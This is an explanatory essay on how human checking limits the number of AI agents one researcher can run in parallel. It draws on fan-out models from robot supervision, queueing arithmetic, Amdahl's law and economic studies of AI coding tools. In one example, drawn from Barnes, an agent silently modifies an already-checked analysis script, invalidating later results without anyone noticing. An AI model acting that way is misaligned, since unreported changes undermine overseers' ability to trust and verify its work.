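# Human review as the limit on how many AI agents one researcher can direct

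## What does it mean to say that human review limits parallel agents?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a command line, without a person approving each step. Programmers use agents to write software, and scientists have begun to use them to run experiments and analyse data. One person can run several at once, each on a separate task; these are called parallel agents. Starting another is easy, but someone still has to check whether its result is right, and many people who work with agents have concluded that this checking limits how many are worth running.

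This checking is usually called review, which means examining a change or a result before anyone accepts it. A program can do it, but human review is done by a person. Most measurements of human review of agents' work come from software companies and public code repositories, where review follows a fixed procedure. Research has a looser procedure, so it helps to follow a task through both procedures.

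### One software task, from instruction to merge

Suppose a developer wants a program to accept dates in a second format. The developer writes an instruction and starts an agent. The agent works in its own copy of the code, because two agents editing the same files would overwrite each other's changes. It edits the code and runs the test suite, a set of programs that run the code and check whether it behaves as specified. If a test fails, the agent edits the code again. When it has finished, it opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes submitted for checking before it joins the shared code.

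The work then comes back to a person. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, automated workflows such as tests do not run by default on changes from the site's own agent, Copilot, until someone has looked at the changes and clicked a button. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that this is because the workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets. The person then reads the change. If something is wrong, they leave a comment, the agent revises the change, and they read it again. Once satisfied, they merge the pull request, which means accepting it into the shared code. If another change has touched the same lines in the meantime, someone has to reconcile the two.

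Bernstein's *Ten worktrees, ten agents, one merge train* (2026) is a developer's account of producing a new version of Bernstein, a software tool, in one afternoon. Ten agents worked in separate copies of the code and opened ten pull requests, with about 12,000 changed lines in all. The developer merged them in dependency order and fixed three conflicts. To read every changed line in a five-hour afternoon, a reviewer would have to read about 40 lines a minute without a pause.

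Running time is how long an agent works before it needs a person. Checking time is how long a person needs to check one agent result, including sending it back for correction. A person's review throughput is how much work they can check properly in a given time, so a pull request approved after a two-second glance doesn't count.

### The same path for a research result

A research task often ends in a number or a plot, and there may be no pull request. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) describes the typical project as a chain of steps that generate data and draw plots, where some steps depend on the output of others. The agent writes and runs a script that produces a data file and then a figure. The researcher looks at the plot, and perhaps the raw data, and decides whether to believe the result.

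Barnes, an astronomer, gives an example of how this goes wrong. A script in step 2 of a project creates a data file that step 8 uses, and the researcher has checked both. Later an agent modifies the step 2 script without alerting anyone, and the step 8 result is now out of date. In a software project that follows the procedure above, the change would have to go through a pull request. A folder of analysis scripts has no such requirement, so the researcher's earlier check can stop being valid without anyone noticing.

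Some researchers build the missing procedure themselves. For *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study that used a game and a conveyor simulator, agents proposed experiment designs, wrote the scripts, launched the runs and drafted the analyses. Before each experiment, the authors froze the plan and stored a digital fingerprint of it that would expose any later change. They tested every analysis script on positive and negative controls before running it on the real results. An automatic check compared every number in the paper with the log files. The authors still reviewed every design and result themselves.

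A program can confirm that the numbers in a paper match the logs, but not that the experiment measured what the paper says it measured. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, makes the same distinction: software checks certify that code matches a test, while research needs a match to a claimed scientific result. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) says there are no criteria for automatically sorting answers into right and wrong when a research question combines information from several databases or clinical systems. People have to review those answers, although a record of the intermediate steps can make the review quicker.

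### Why reading used to keep pace with writing

None of this was much of a problem while people wrote the code. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) attributes the old balance to "a happy accident of relative speed". Review kept up because junior engineers took longer to write a change than their seniors took to read it. The software developer Armin Ronacher makes the same observation in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) and answers the objection that reviews were always slow. He attributes the delay to reviews sitting in queues until someone picked them up. Reviewing was still usually less work than writing, and in teams where everyone did both, nobody felt the need to program more slowly.

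The cost of writing code also limited how much work reached engineers. Fung (2026), in *Running an AI-native engineering org*, recalls that companies built their whole planning process around the cost of engineers' time. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), Harjot Gill, who heads a company that sells AI review software, says that product managers therefore used to prune the list of requests before anyone wrote code, and that this filter is now gone.

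A rough calculation shows how much review time could grow as developers produce more code. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers at large organisations spent 10 to 15 percent of their working hours reviewing other people's code. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, significant lines per change rose by 106 percent in a year and changes per developer by 51 percent. Together, these increases mean about three times as many lines per developer. If people read every line at the old speed, review would take 30 to 45 percent of the working week. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers at the company, which makes the Claude models, ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. At that rate, review would take 80 to 120 percent of the week. These figures are imprecise because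 the calculation mixes companies and treats all lines as equally hard to read. But at eightfold output, developers have either changed how they review code or spend most or all of their working time on it.

Osmani and Ronacher differ slightly on what is in short supply. Osmani thinks it is confidence, because people have not become faster at making sure a change is right. This is hard partly because an agent's reasoning usually disappears once the code exists, so the reader has to reconstruct why the code looks as it does. Osmani thinks having the agent record what it tried to do and what it ruled out can fix that part. Ronacher starts from queues: "If input grows faster than throughput, you have an accumulating failure". The remedy is to throttle the input, as some open-source projects do when they automatically close pull requests from people they do not yet trust. Ronacher also sees a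 more basic limit that has little to do with reading speed. As long as a person is accountable for what ships, that person has to understand it, and Ronacher does not see how accountability could pass to a machine.

### Three claims that sound alike

"Review is the bottleneck" can mean at least three things. The time claim is that checking takes up much of a person's working time. The binding-limit claim is that checking is the only constraint whose loosening would raise total output. The strict claim is that no improvement in how the agents produce work helps at all until checking improves.

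The time claim is the easiest to test and probably the safest. Barnes writes that agents can produce thousands of lines of working code in minutes and that validating them can take days or weeks. This is one scientist's judgement, not a measurement, but time logs could settle it. The claim would be false if people who direct several agents spent about as much of the week checking as developers did before, and the rest writing instructions or waiting.

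Checking can also fill most of a researcher's day without being the binding limit. A researcher might check results for five hours a day and spend the other three waiting for a computing cluster. A second reviewer would not produce any more results, because the work would still have to wait for the cluster. Review can also be the binding limit when it takes little of anyone's time. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes a week at Google Cloud in which one pull request waited for a reviewer in another time zone and held up two others that depended on it. The reading itself may have needed very little time.

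One could test whether human review is the limit by adding reviewing hours, leaving the agents unchanged, and seeing whether more properly checked work comes out. If it does not, something else is the limit. An easier check is to see who is waiting. Finished results piling up unread are evidence that review is the limit, while a person sitting idle until agents finish is evidence against it. An empty queue is harder to interpret, because reviewers may have emptied it by skimming. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of review from thousands of blog posts and forum threads. The theory's first proposition, presented as a hypothesis for others to test, is that a higher load makes review shallower.

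Evidence about which limit binds is mixed, even within one company. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. Yet Anthropic also says that source control, the system that stores and combines everyone's changes, became its biggest development bottleneck when merges per day grew more than tenfold, and that it replaced the system within five months. Both can be true at different times, as in the textile industry Ronacher recalls, where faster weaving made yarn the constraint and faster spinning then made fibre the constraint. In the survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders that Kerner reports, fewer than half (45 percent) named code review capacity as the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A seller of review software sponsored the survey.

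The strict claim goes further than the evidence. Boonstra comes close to making it, writing that "Better prompts and faster models won't fix" the human bottleneck. Superset, which sells software for managing coding agents, applies the claim to the number of agents per person in *Managing coding agents in parallel*. It argues that better models will not take its developers from seven agents each to 100, because every agent needs a human to review its code, give feedback and choose its next task. The claim rests on Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, a school of factory management which holds that speeding up any step other than the bottleneck does not increase total output. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) applies this theory directly to code review.

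Goldratt's rule holds for agents that only produce more or faster, but an agent that makes fewer mistakes also shortens the checking. If each reading takes 20 minutes and a task needs three rounds, checking takes an hour. Halving the rounds would let the same person check twice as many tasks without reading faster. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* itself recommends a remedy of this kind, constraining agents with written specifications so that they produce less code with fewer defects. One well-measured case in which a better model raised the amount of properly checked work, with the same reviewers taking the same care, would refute the strict claim. There are already hints of such a case. In *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*, Duthu (2026) reports going from two agents to as many as a dozen in eleven weeks, although Duthu too now finds that reviewing is the bottleneck.

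Monperrus agrees that human review holds up agents' output but argues that agents can now serve every purpose of review and that requiring a human to read the output is no longer necessary.

### Checking one's own agents and checking a colleague's submission

A researcher who directs five agents checks work they asked for. Most of the data concern a colleague or volunteer open-source maintainer who reviews a pull request that another person submitted. Both jobs involve reading the work, but nearly everything else about them is different.

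The researcher knows what the task was for, but a colleague reviewing the work may not. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with experience of code review and concluded that AI tools can make a change easier to produce without making it easier to review. When a submission lacks a rationale, evidence that it works, or anyone to look after it later, the reviewer has to supply what is missing. Rahman and colleagues call this burden reviewability debt. A researcher working alone can't pass the burden to anyone else, but can start fewer agents, an option most reviewers don't have.

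The researcher is also the less independent judge, because the person who wrote an instruction is badly placed to notice if it rested on a misunderstanding. GitHub's rules reflect a similar worry. According to GitHub, when a project requires approvals, a person who asked Copilot for a pull request may approve it, but that approval does not count and someone else's is needed. Since September 2026, the other approver need not be human. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let approvals from Copilot's review tool count towards the required number, though the setting is off by default.

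Public records don't clearly separate directing an agent from judging its work. In the repositories that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5 percent. Agents' work gets independent review more often than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less often if the developer counts as the author. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, sorted human comments by their wording and compared the two kinds of pull request within the same repositories. About 26 percent of the comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failed check, against under 2 percent on people's. A count of comments therefore partly measures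 directing rather than judging. If a developer reads an agent's change in an editor before opening the pull request, the records don't show it.

Some software figures apply better than others to a researcher directing several agents. Reading and understanding a change of a given size should take about as long, perhaps a little less for someone who set the task. Figures for how many days a pull request waits for a colleague are almost no use to the researcher. Advice for solo programmers doesn't transfer easily either. Osmani thinks a lone developer whose project has no users can reasonably rely on tests and read only the parts that matter, because little happens if the code breaks. A researcher may also work alone, but other people will build on the numbers in their paper.

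## How many agents can one person's checking time support?

A person who means to check every result can estimate how many agents to run from two numbers, the running time and the checking time. Call them T and c. Suppose each agent works for exactly T minutes, waits while the person spends c minutes checking its result, and then starts its next task. Each agent goes through a cycle of T + c minutes and takes c minutes of the person's time per cycle. The largest number of agents the person can keep busy is therefore

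N = (T + c)/c = 1 + T/c

With one-hour runs and 15-minute checks, that comes to 75/15, or five agents. Four of them run while the person checks the fifth, and the first finishes its next run just as the person finishes checking all five. The person checks without a pause, completing four checks an hour. A sixth agent would not change that number and would only make every result wait 15 minutes for its check.

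Below the ceiling, output grows with the number of agents, because each one adds a result every 75 minutes (0.8 an hour). Above it, output is 60/c results an hour, regardless of running time. If the agents finished in 30 minutes instead of 60, the ceiling would fall from five agents to three, but output would stay at four results an hour. A high ceiling can therefore simply mean that the agents are slow. If the person could check a result in 7.5 minutes instead of 15, the ceiling would rise to nine agents and output could double to eight results an hour.

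The formula works only if c includes all the time the researcher spends on each result. If the agents aren't working through a ready-made list, the researcher also has to decide what each should do next and write the instruction. If that takes five minutes per result, the human time per result rises to 20 minutes, the ceiling falls to four agents and output falls to three results an hour.

### The same formula for operators of robots

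Olsen and Goodrich of Brigham Young University worked out this formula more than twenty years ago, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, for people who steer several robots at once. They call the number of robots one person can operate the fan-out. Their version of running time is neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Their version of checking time is interaction effort, roughly the time an operator must spend on a robot before leaving it alone again. Fan-out is the sum of neglect time and interaction effort, divided by interaction effort.

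*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) extends the idea to robots that differ from one another. A team is feasible only if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to the others. The same test applies to a researcher whose agents do different jobs. Suppose one agent needs a one-minute decision every ten minutes, and another runs for two hours and produces a result that takes 15 minutes to check. Together they take only about a fifth of the researcher's time, but the first agent will sometimes have to wait while the researcher finishes the long check.

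Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested what people do with more robots than they can handle. Groups of eight raced for cash prizes to find ten targets in a simulated maze. Each person had 18 robots, and the experimenters counted how many were moving on average. With the simplest robots, which stopped at the first obstacle, people kept about 1.5 moving. With robots that could plan a path around nearby obstacles, the figure was 5.1. It rose to 9.1 when the experimenters thinned out the obstacles, so that the robots could go longer without help. Even then, half the robots stood idle. (This way of counting leaves out a robot that stands still while the operator deals with it. In the worked case above it would give four agents, not five.)

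The races also tested the formula. All the robots had the same controls, so each should have needed the same amount of attention per instruction, however clever it was. Olsen and Wood could not measure attention directly, so they calculated it from how long the robots moved and how many moved at once. In the main race it came to 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88 for the three types of robot, with no statistically significant difference. The cleverer robots had a higher fan-out because they ran for longer. With a smaller display that forced people to scroll, attention per robot rose by 25 to 46 percent, and the fan-out of the best robots fell from 5.1 to 4.0.

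Another race varied only the robots' speed. With robots that bounced off obstacles, people kept 4.4 moving at the lowest speed and 1.6 at the highest, so slowing the robots raised the ceiling without making them more capable. The results also give a reason to doubt that c is constant. Attention per robot rose by about 40 percent, from about 2.5 when fewer than two robots were moving to 3.5 when 4.4 were. Olsen and Wood attribute this to the work of monitoring all the robots and switching between them. If checking time in the worked case rose by the same proportion, from 15 minutes to 21, the ceiling would be just under four agents.

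Crandall and colleagues observed a different response to overload. They gave 24 people three robots each and predicted their finishing times from another group's neglect and interaction times. The predictions were mostly close, but people finished faster than predicted in complicated mazes with robots that needed an instruction at every junction. The model implied that three robots would do no better than two in those conditions. People had spread the robots over different regions, waited for a target to appear near one, and ignored the rest. This worked because any robot could collect any target.

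A researcher who sets several agents to work on the same question can likewise take one good answer and leave the others unread. But if the agents run separate experiments that will all go into a paper, the researcher can't leave any of the results unread. The robot experiments are also a poor guide to how long a check takes, because an operator can see on the screen whether a robot has reached its target, whereas a researcher may need the whole checking time to find out whether a result is right.

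### When results arrive at uneven intervals

Agents finish at irregular times, and some results take much longer to check than others. A standard operations research model for this is the machine-repair queue, in which N machines break down at random and one repairer fixes them one at a time. Here, a finished agent is the broken machine, and the person checking its work is the repairer. In the usual version, running times and checking times are exponentially distributed, which means that many are short, a few are very long, and the time a run has already taken doesn't help predict how much is left.

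When k results are unread, counting the one the person is reading, the other N − k agents are still running. New results therefore arrive at a rate of (N − k)/T, and the person clears them at a rate of 1/c. In the long run, k rises from any given value to the next as often as it falls back, so having k + 1 unread results is (N − k) × c/T times as likely as having k. With five agents and c/T = 1/4, the relative likelihoods of zero to five unread results are 1, 1.25, 1.25, 0.94, 0.47 and 0.12, which add up to 5.02. The person therefore has nothing to check for 1/5.02 of the time, or 20 percent. During the other 80 percent they clear four results an hour, which makes 3.2 an hour overall.

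The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of agents, always with runs of 60 minutes and checks of 15 minutes on average.

| Agents | Checked results per hour, fixed times | Checked results per hour, random times | Average wait for a check, random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | none |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.20 | 7 minutes |
| 5 | 4.00 | 3.20 | 19 minutes |
| 7 | 4.00 | 3.75 | 37 minutes |
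| 10 | 4.00 | 3.98 | 76 minutes |

Randomness makes the limit less sharp. Adding agents beyond five now helps, because the extra ones supply results when the person would otherwise have nothing to read. But doubling the agents from five to ten increases the number of checked results by only about 24 percent. On average, six of the ten agents are idle at any moment, and a typical result waits longer to be checked than it took to produce. The tenth agent adds one checked result every 31 hours.

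Whether a sixth or seventh agent is worth having depends on what an idle agent costs and what the person does when no result is waiting. With five agents, that is 20 percent of the time, and a researcher with a paper to write loses little of it. Real checking times may vary less than the exponential distribution assumes, in which case five agents would produce between 3.2 and 4 results an hour. As long as checking times are exponentially distributed, output depends on the average length of a run but not on how much run lengths vary.

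In the queue, checking becomes the binding limit as the number of agents grows from five to ten. With five agents, halving the checking time would raise output from 3.2 to about 4.2 results an hour, and doubling the number of agents would raise it slightly less, so both limit output. With ten agents, halving the checking time would raise output by 77 percent, to about 7 results an hour, while adding any number of agents would raise it by at most half a percent.

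### Amdahl's law and the whole project

The ceiling concerns a steady stream of tasks. For a project with a fixed amount of work, the relevant rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from the design of parallel computers and bears the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a share s of the work cannot go any faster and the rest becomes k times as fast, the whole becomes

1/(s + (1 − s)/k)

times as fast. However large k gets, the result never exceeds 1/s.

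In a 40-hour project, a researcher might spend 36 hours doing the work and four hours checking it. If agents make the 36 hours of work ten times as fast, the project takes 3.6 + 4 = 7.6 hours, a speed-up of 5.3. Checking still takes four hours, but that is now more than half of the researcher's time instead of a tenth. Even with infinitely fast agents, the project would take four hours, a speed-up of ten. For developers who spend 10 to 15 percent of their hours on review, as in the earlier estimate, the law limits the speed-up to between 6.7 and ten times.

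These caps assume that an agent's work takes no longer to check than the researcher's own. That is optimistic, because researchers already know why each step of their own work is there. If checking took eight hours instead of four, agents could make the 40-hour project at most five times as fast. Checking is also unlikely to be the only part that is hard to speed up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use agents, predicts that the least automatable tasks will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and names computing power as another limit. Time spent waiting for a computing cluster therefore also belongs in s.

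### Do longer runs raise the ceiling?

The formula suggests that giving each agent a longer task is an easy way to direct more of them. Agents can take on longer tasks than they used to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold in a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. People are also handing over longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the share of individual users who gave OpenAI's Codex agent at least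 one task that would take a person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026.

Longer runs let one person direct more agents only if checking time grows more slowly than running time. Suppose runs lengthen from one hour to four. If a check still takes 15 minutes, the maximum rises from five agents to 17. If checking time grows in proportion, to an hour, the maximum stays at five.

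The truth probably lies in between, since part of each check takes the same time however long the agent ran. Suppose the person needs nine minutes to recall what the task was about, plus six minutes for every hour the agent ran. One-hour runs again need 15 minutes and allow five agents. Four-hour runs need 33 minutes and allow eight. The gain then tapers off, and no run length would let the person direct more than 11 agents, because every extra hour of running adds six minutes of checking.

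A longer time horizon doesn't necessarily mean longer runs, either. METR measures the horizon in human time, and an agent may do a day's human work in much less than a day. Suppose a new model does four hours of human work in one hour, while the old model did one hour's worth in the same time. The result is four times as large, and if it takes four times as long to check, the ceiling drops from five agents to two. The researcher is no better or worse off, because each check also covers four times as much work. They would benefit if an hour of checking covered more work, but the number of agents is a poor measure of that.

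Direct measurements of how checking time grows with task length are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI, which used an AI classifier to judge how agents had done on its researchers' tasks between January and July 2026. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention, and the need for steering rose with complexity. In the formula, a four-hour run interrupted once halfway counts as two two-hour runs. The data don't include how long the interventions took or how much time researchers spent on the finished results, so they can't establish whether checking time grows as fast as task length. They do suggest that running time, meaning the time an agent works without a person, grows more slowly than task length.

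The horizon figures also come from the kind of work that is easiest to check, since a program can score most of METR's tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mentions follow-up work in which agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a more research-like test from the November update, in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. A researcher would spend time checking results like these and get nothing usable from them.

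The figures are somewhat uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, the 27-hour figure could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

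A more serious objection, from Naam (2026) in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. Naam compared horizons estimated from models' benchmark scores with data on the same models from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap must come from comparing tidy test problems with employees' actual requests, and the benchmark-based estimates are themselves extrapolations. Still, Naam's figures imply an internal horizon at OpenAI of roughly 12 minutes of human work. A researcher who can rely on an agent only for tasks of that size has little time to attend to other agents before having to return to it.

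### What the arithmetic leaves out

In the queue model, surplus agents do no harm because they simply wait, but they reduce output if each one makes every check a little slower. Olsen and Goodrich thought that the effort of taking in a robot's situation after switching to it was probably the largest contributor to the upper limit on fan-out, regardless of the robots' abilities. They expected this effort to grow with the number of robots, and they saw a serious problem when the robots were of different kinds. If, for illustration, each agent beyond the first added one minute to every check, five agents would produce about 3.2 results an hour even with otherwise fixed times, and ten would produce only 2.5. Whether starting more agents leaves output flat or lowers it therefore depends on how much switching slows the checks, which varies from person to person and task to task.

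Unnecessary interruptions add to that burden. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the standard formula assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator moves from one robot to the next in sequence and there are no false alarms. An agent that stops to ask something already covered in its instructions is raising a false alarm. The answer may take only ten seconds, but the researcher has lost track of what they were checking.

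The model also leaves out fatigue. It assumes that a researcher who makes four checks an hour will do the last of the 32 checks in an eight-hour day as quickly and carefully as the first. The robot experiments provide little evidence on this because no one in them worked for more than two hours. Olsen and Wood observed that supervising several robots was clearly more tiring than supervising one, and that people who weren't offered a prize often kept fewer robots going than they could have. If a researcher can check properly for only four hours a day, the daily output is at most 16 results, however many agents they run.

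The formula also assumes that the person is there whenever agents are running, which isn't true overnight. A researcher who can check 32 results tomorrow could start 32 agents this evening, more than six times the ceiling of five, and check all their results the next day. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, but this ratio does not show how many agents ran at once or how much of their work anyone checked.

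Researchers can legitimately raise this ceiling by discarding some results unread, which is mostly not an option in ordinary software work. Suppose ten agents try ten variants of a training method, a script ranks them by test score, and the researcher checks only the best two. Checking then takes 30 minutes for ten results, or three minutes each, which raises the ceiling to 21 agents. Crandall's operators did much the same when they ignored robots in regions where no target had appeared. Ranking by score works only if the score measures what the researcher cares about. When scores are partly luck, the best of ten looks better than it is, so the top two need a more careful check than a single result would.

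Rework, however, lowers the number of finished tasks. The worked case assumes one run and one check per task. If half of all results go back for another attempt, a task takes two runs and two checks on average, and the 3.2 checks an hour yield only 1.6 finished tasks. A researcher who assigns tasks at the model's time horizon should expect about that failure rate, because the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Shorter tasks that succeed three times out of four would raise the yield to 2.4 an hour if runs and checks took as long as before. In practice, both would take less time, and each finished task would be worth less.

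## When agents write more code, does more finished work come out?

If checking limits what agents contribute, companies that adopt them should produce much more code but only a little more finished software. Two teams of economists found this pattern in the records of many thousands of developers. The pattern alone doesn't show that review is the cause, because software goes through several other stages before reaching users, including some before anyone opens a pull request.

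### How gains shrink between code and release

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied the effects of three kinds of AI tool among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents edit files and run tests while the developer watches and approves their changes. Autonomous agents take a task, work on it alone and return a pull request, so they most resemble the parallel agents a researcher might direct. The economists combined public records with confidential usage data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells its Copilot tools.

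A before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect, because people tend to adopt a tool when they are about to do a lot of work. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had a similar record over the preceding 12 weeks, and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because many current developers use AI without leaving a public trace. They then compared how much each developer's output had changed relative to their match's 21 to 30 weeks later, after the initial experimenting had died down.

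The researchers ran the same comparison on two tools without AI to see how much of the effect might still come from busy people trying new things. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, which are saved bundles of related code changes. Adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23 percent more commits, far less than the 109 percent increase for interactive agents.

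The table gives the average rise for each tool, relative to the developer's own earlier output. The row for autonomous agents counts only work the agents themselves submitted.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Interactive agents | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Autonomous agents | 658% | 34% | 72% | 14% | not measured |

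Adding up the rows gives the study's headline figures: roughly 180 percent more commits, 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases (packaged versions of the software, each with its own version number).

The 30 percent increase in releases includes nothing from autonomous agents. They can't publish releases themselves, and the economists had no good way to isolate what they contributed to releases that people published. Excluding their commits as well, commits rose 145 percent and releases rose 30 percent. That gap is still large, but it comes from tools that a developer supervises continuously. These data don't show how much of the extra code from agents that work alone reached users.

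The averages also make the gap look somewhat larger than it is. Each developer's percentage increase counts equally, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two adds as much to the average as someone who goes from 50 to 100. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active quarter, who made about 21 commits a week. The release figures cover only people who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that was 2,800 people, compared with 17,346 for commits. People who publish releases are probably among the more active developers, whose commits rose less. This difference between the groups can't explain the whole gap, because gains also shrank at stages closer to release when Demirer and colleagues estimated the effects separately for developers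 with different levels of activity.

### How much of the loss comes before review

With interactive agents, the gain falls from 109 percent in commits to 20 percent in releases. About half of that fall, from 109 to 65, happens before anyone opens a pull request. Colleagues only start reviewing at that point, so their reviews can't explain it. Developers may be discarding or reworking what the agent wrote before they show it to anyone. If so, this half is more relevant to a researcher, who also checks results before anyone else sees them. But the data don't record what developers did between the commit and the pull request.

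The other half includes review by colleagues, testing, packaging and deciding that there is enough new material for a release. GitHub-wide totals suggest that reviewers in public projects have accepted a lot of the extra code. Since early 2025, monthly merged pull requests have risen well above their earlier trend, and by more than new projects have. If reviewers had been unable to accept more work, merges would have stayed close to the old trend.

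### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of software production in six stages: lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage after the first combines the output of the previous stage with new effort on review, coordination and design decisions. An agent can supply some of this effort, but the economists assume that the agent's output is useless until a person has reviewed it. Because this is an assumption, the model's good fit to the data is not evidence that human review is indispensable.

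How much of a gain remains after each stage depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra code without extra human effort adds nothing. At one or above, enough extra code could raise output without limit. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, much closer to zero than to one.

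Suppose AI multiplies the code entering a stage by A, while human effort at that stage stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.25, the stage's output grows by the factor

G = (w/A³ + 1 − w)^(−1/3)

Here w is the weight of the incoming code. At the start, 1 percent more code raises the stage's output by w percent, and 1 percent more human effort raises it by 1 − w percent.

With equal weights, w is 1/2. Doubling the code gives (1/16 + 1/2)^(−1/3), or 1.21, so output rises by 21 percent. Ten times as much code raises it by just under 26 percent. With unlimited code, the first term disappears, leaving the cube root of 2, so output rises by only about 26 percent. At that limit, output is proportional to human effort, so 10 percent more effort produces 10 percent more finished work. If the elasticity were 0.5, unlimited code would double output. Amdahl's law predicts the same limit for a job in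 which half the work can't go faster.

The economists' own estimate of the weight is 0.75, which would allow a gain of up to 59 percent at a single stage. But code passes through five stages after the first, and each one reduces the gain. Given autocomplete's 228 percent rise in lines, the formula predicts rises of 54, 30, 19, 13 and 9 percent at the later stages. The measured rises were 51, 36, 11, 14 and 10 percent. The predictions fit well, though the economists chose two of the formula's values to match these five measurements. With the same weight and elasticity, even unlimited code would raise releases by only a little over 9 percent.

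Interactive agents raised releases by 20 percent, about twice that cap. Demirer and colleagues attribute the excess to agents also helping at later stages, such as by summarising changes or pointing the reviewer to relevant code. That explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the gap could narrow as agents take over more of the later work. The 0.25 estimate comes entirely from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022, and nobody has estimated the figure for agents. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive.

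The model doesn't separate review from other human effort. A low elasticity would also result if the scarce input were time to decide what to build. For a researcher, human effort would include choosing and interpreting experiments as well as checking the agents' output.

### What happened inside companies

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured review directly. Their records come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work, and cover code, calendars and task tickets across hundreds of firms. Their main measure of finished work is the resolved issue, a ticket in the task tracker Jira that counts as resolved once the work is in use.

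Chen and Stratton compare firms across their whole sample that adopted agents at different times. If one firm adopts agents in June and another in December, for example, they can compare how both change between those months, while only the first has agents. The method works if the firms would otherwise have developed alike. They argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long legal approval, security checks and trials take, which should have little to do with a firm's growth. That argument would be weaker if some firms hurried the purchase because they had a large project coming up.

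The sample and the estimates have changed between versions of the paper. An early summary by Jellyfish describes 500 companies and 100,000 engineers. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms. The November version covers 655 and adds five months of data. The November figures here come from Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, an essay on that version.

| After a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
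|---|---|---|
| Data run to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | no significant change | +14%, borderline |
| Time from submission to approval | longer | +56% |

Both versions show code growing much faster than finished work, but they differ on whether finished work grew at all. The August version ruled out a rise in resolved issues of more than 12 percent, while the November version estimated a rise of 13.7 percent. Agents may have become more useful between March and August, or firms may have learned to use them better, but the change in the sample could also have moved the estimate.

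Chen and Stratton find a smaller rise in code than the GitHub study does, partly because they compare whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the tools. They also checked whether issues had become bigger, which would hide a real gain, by using a program to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. The average predicted time did not change.

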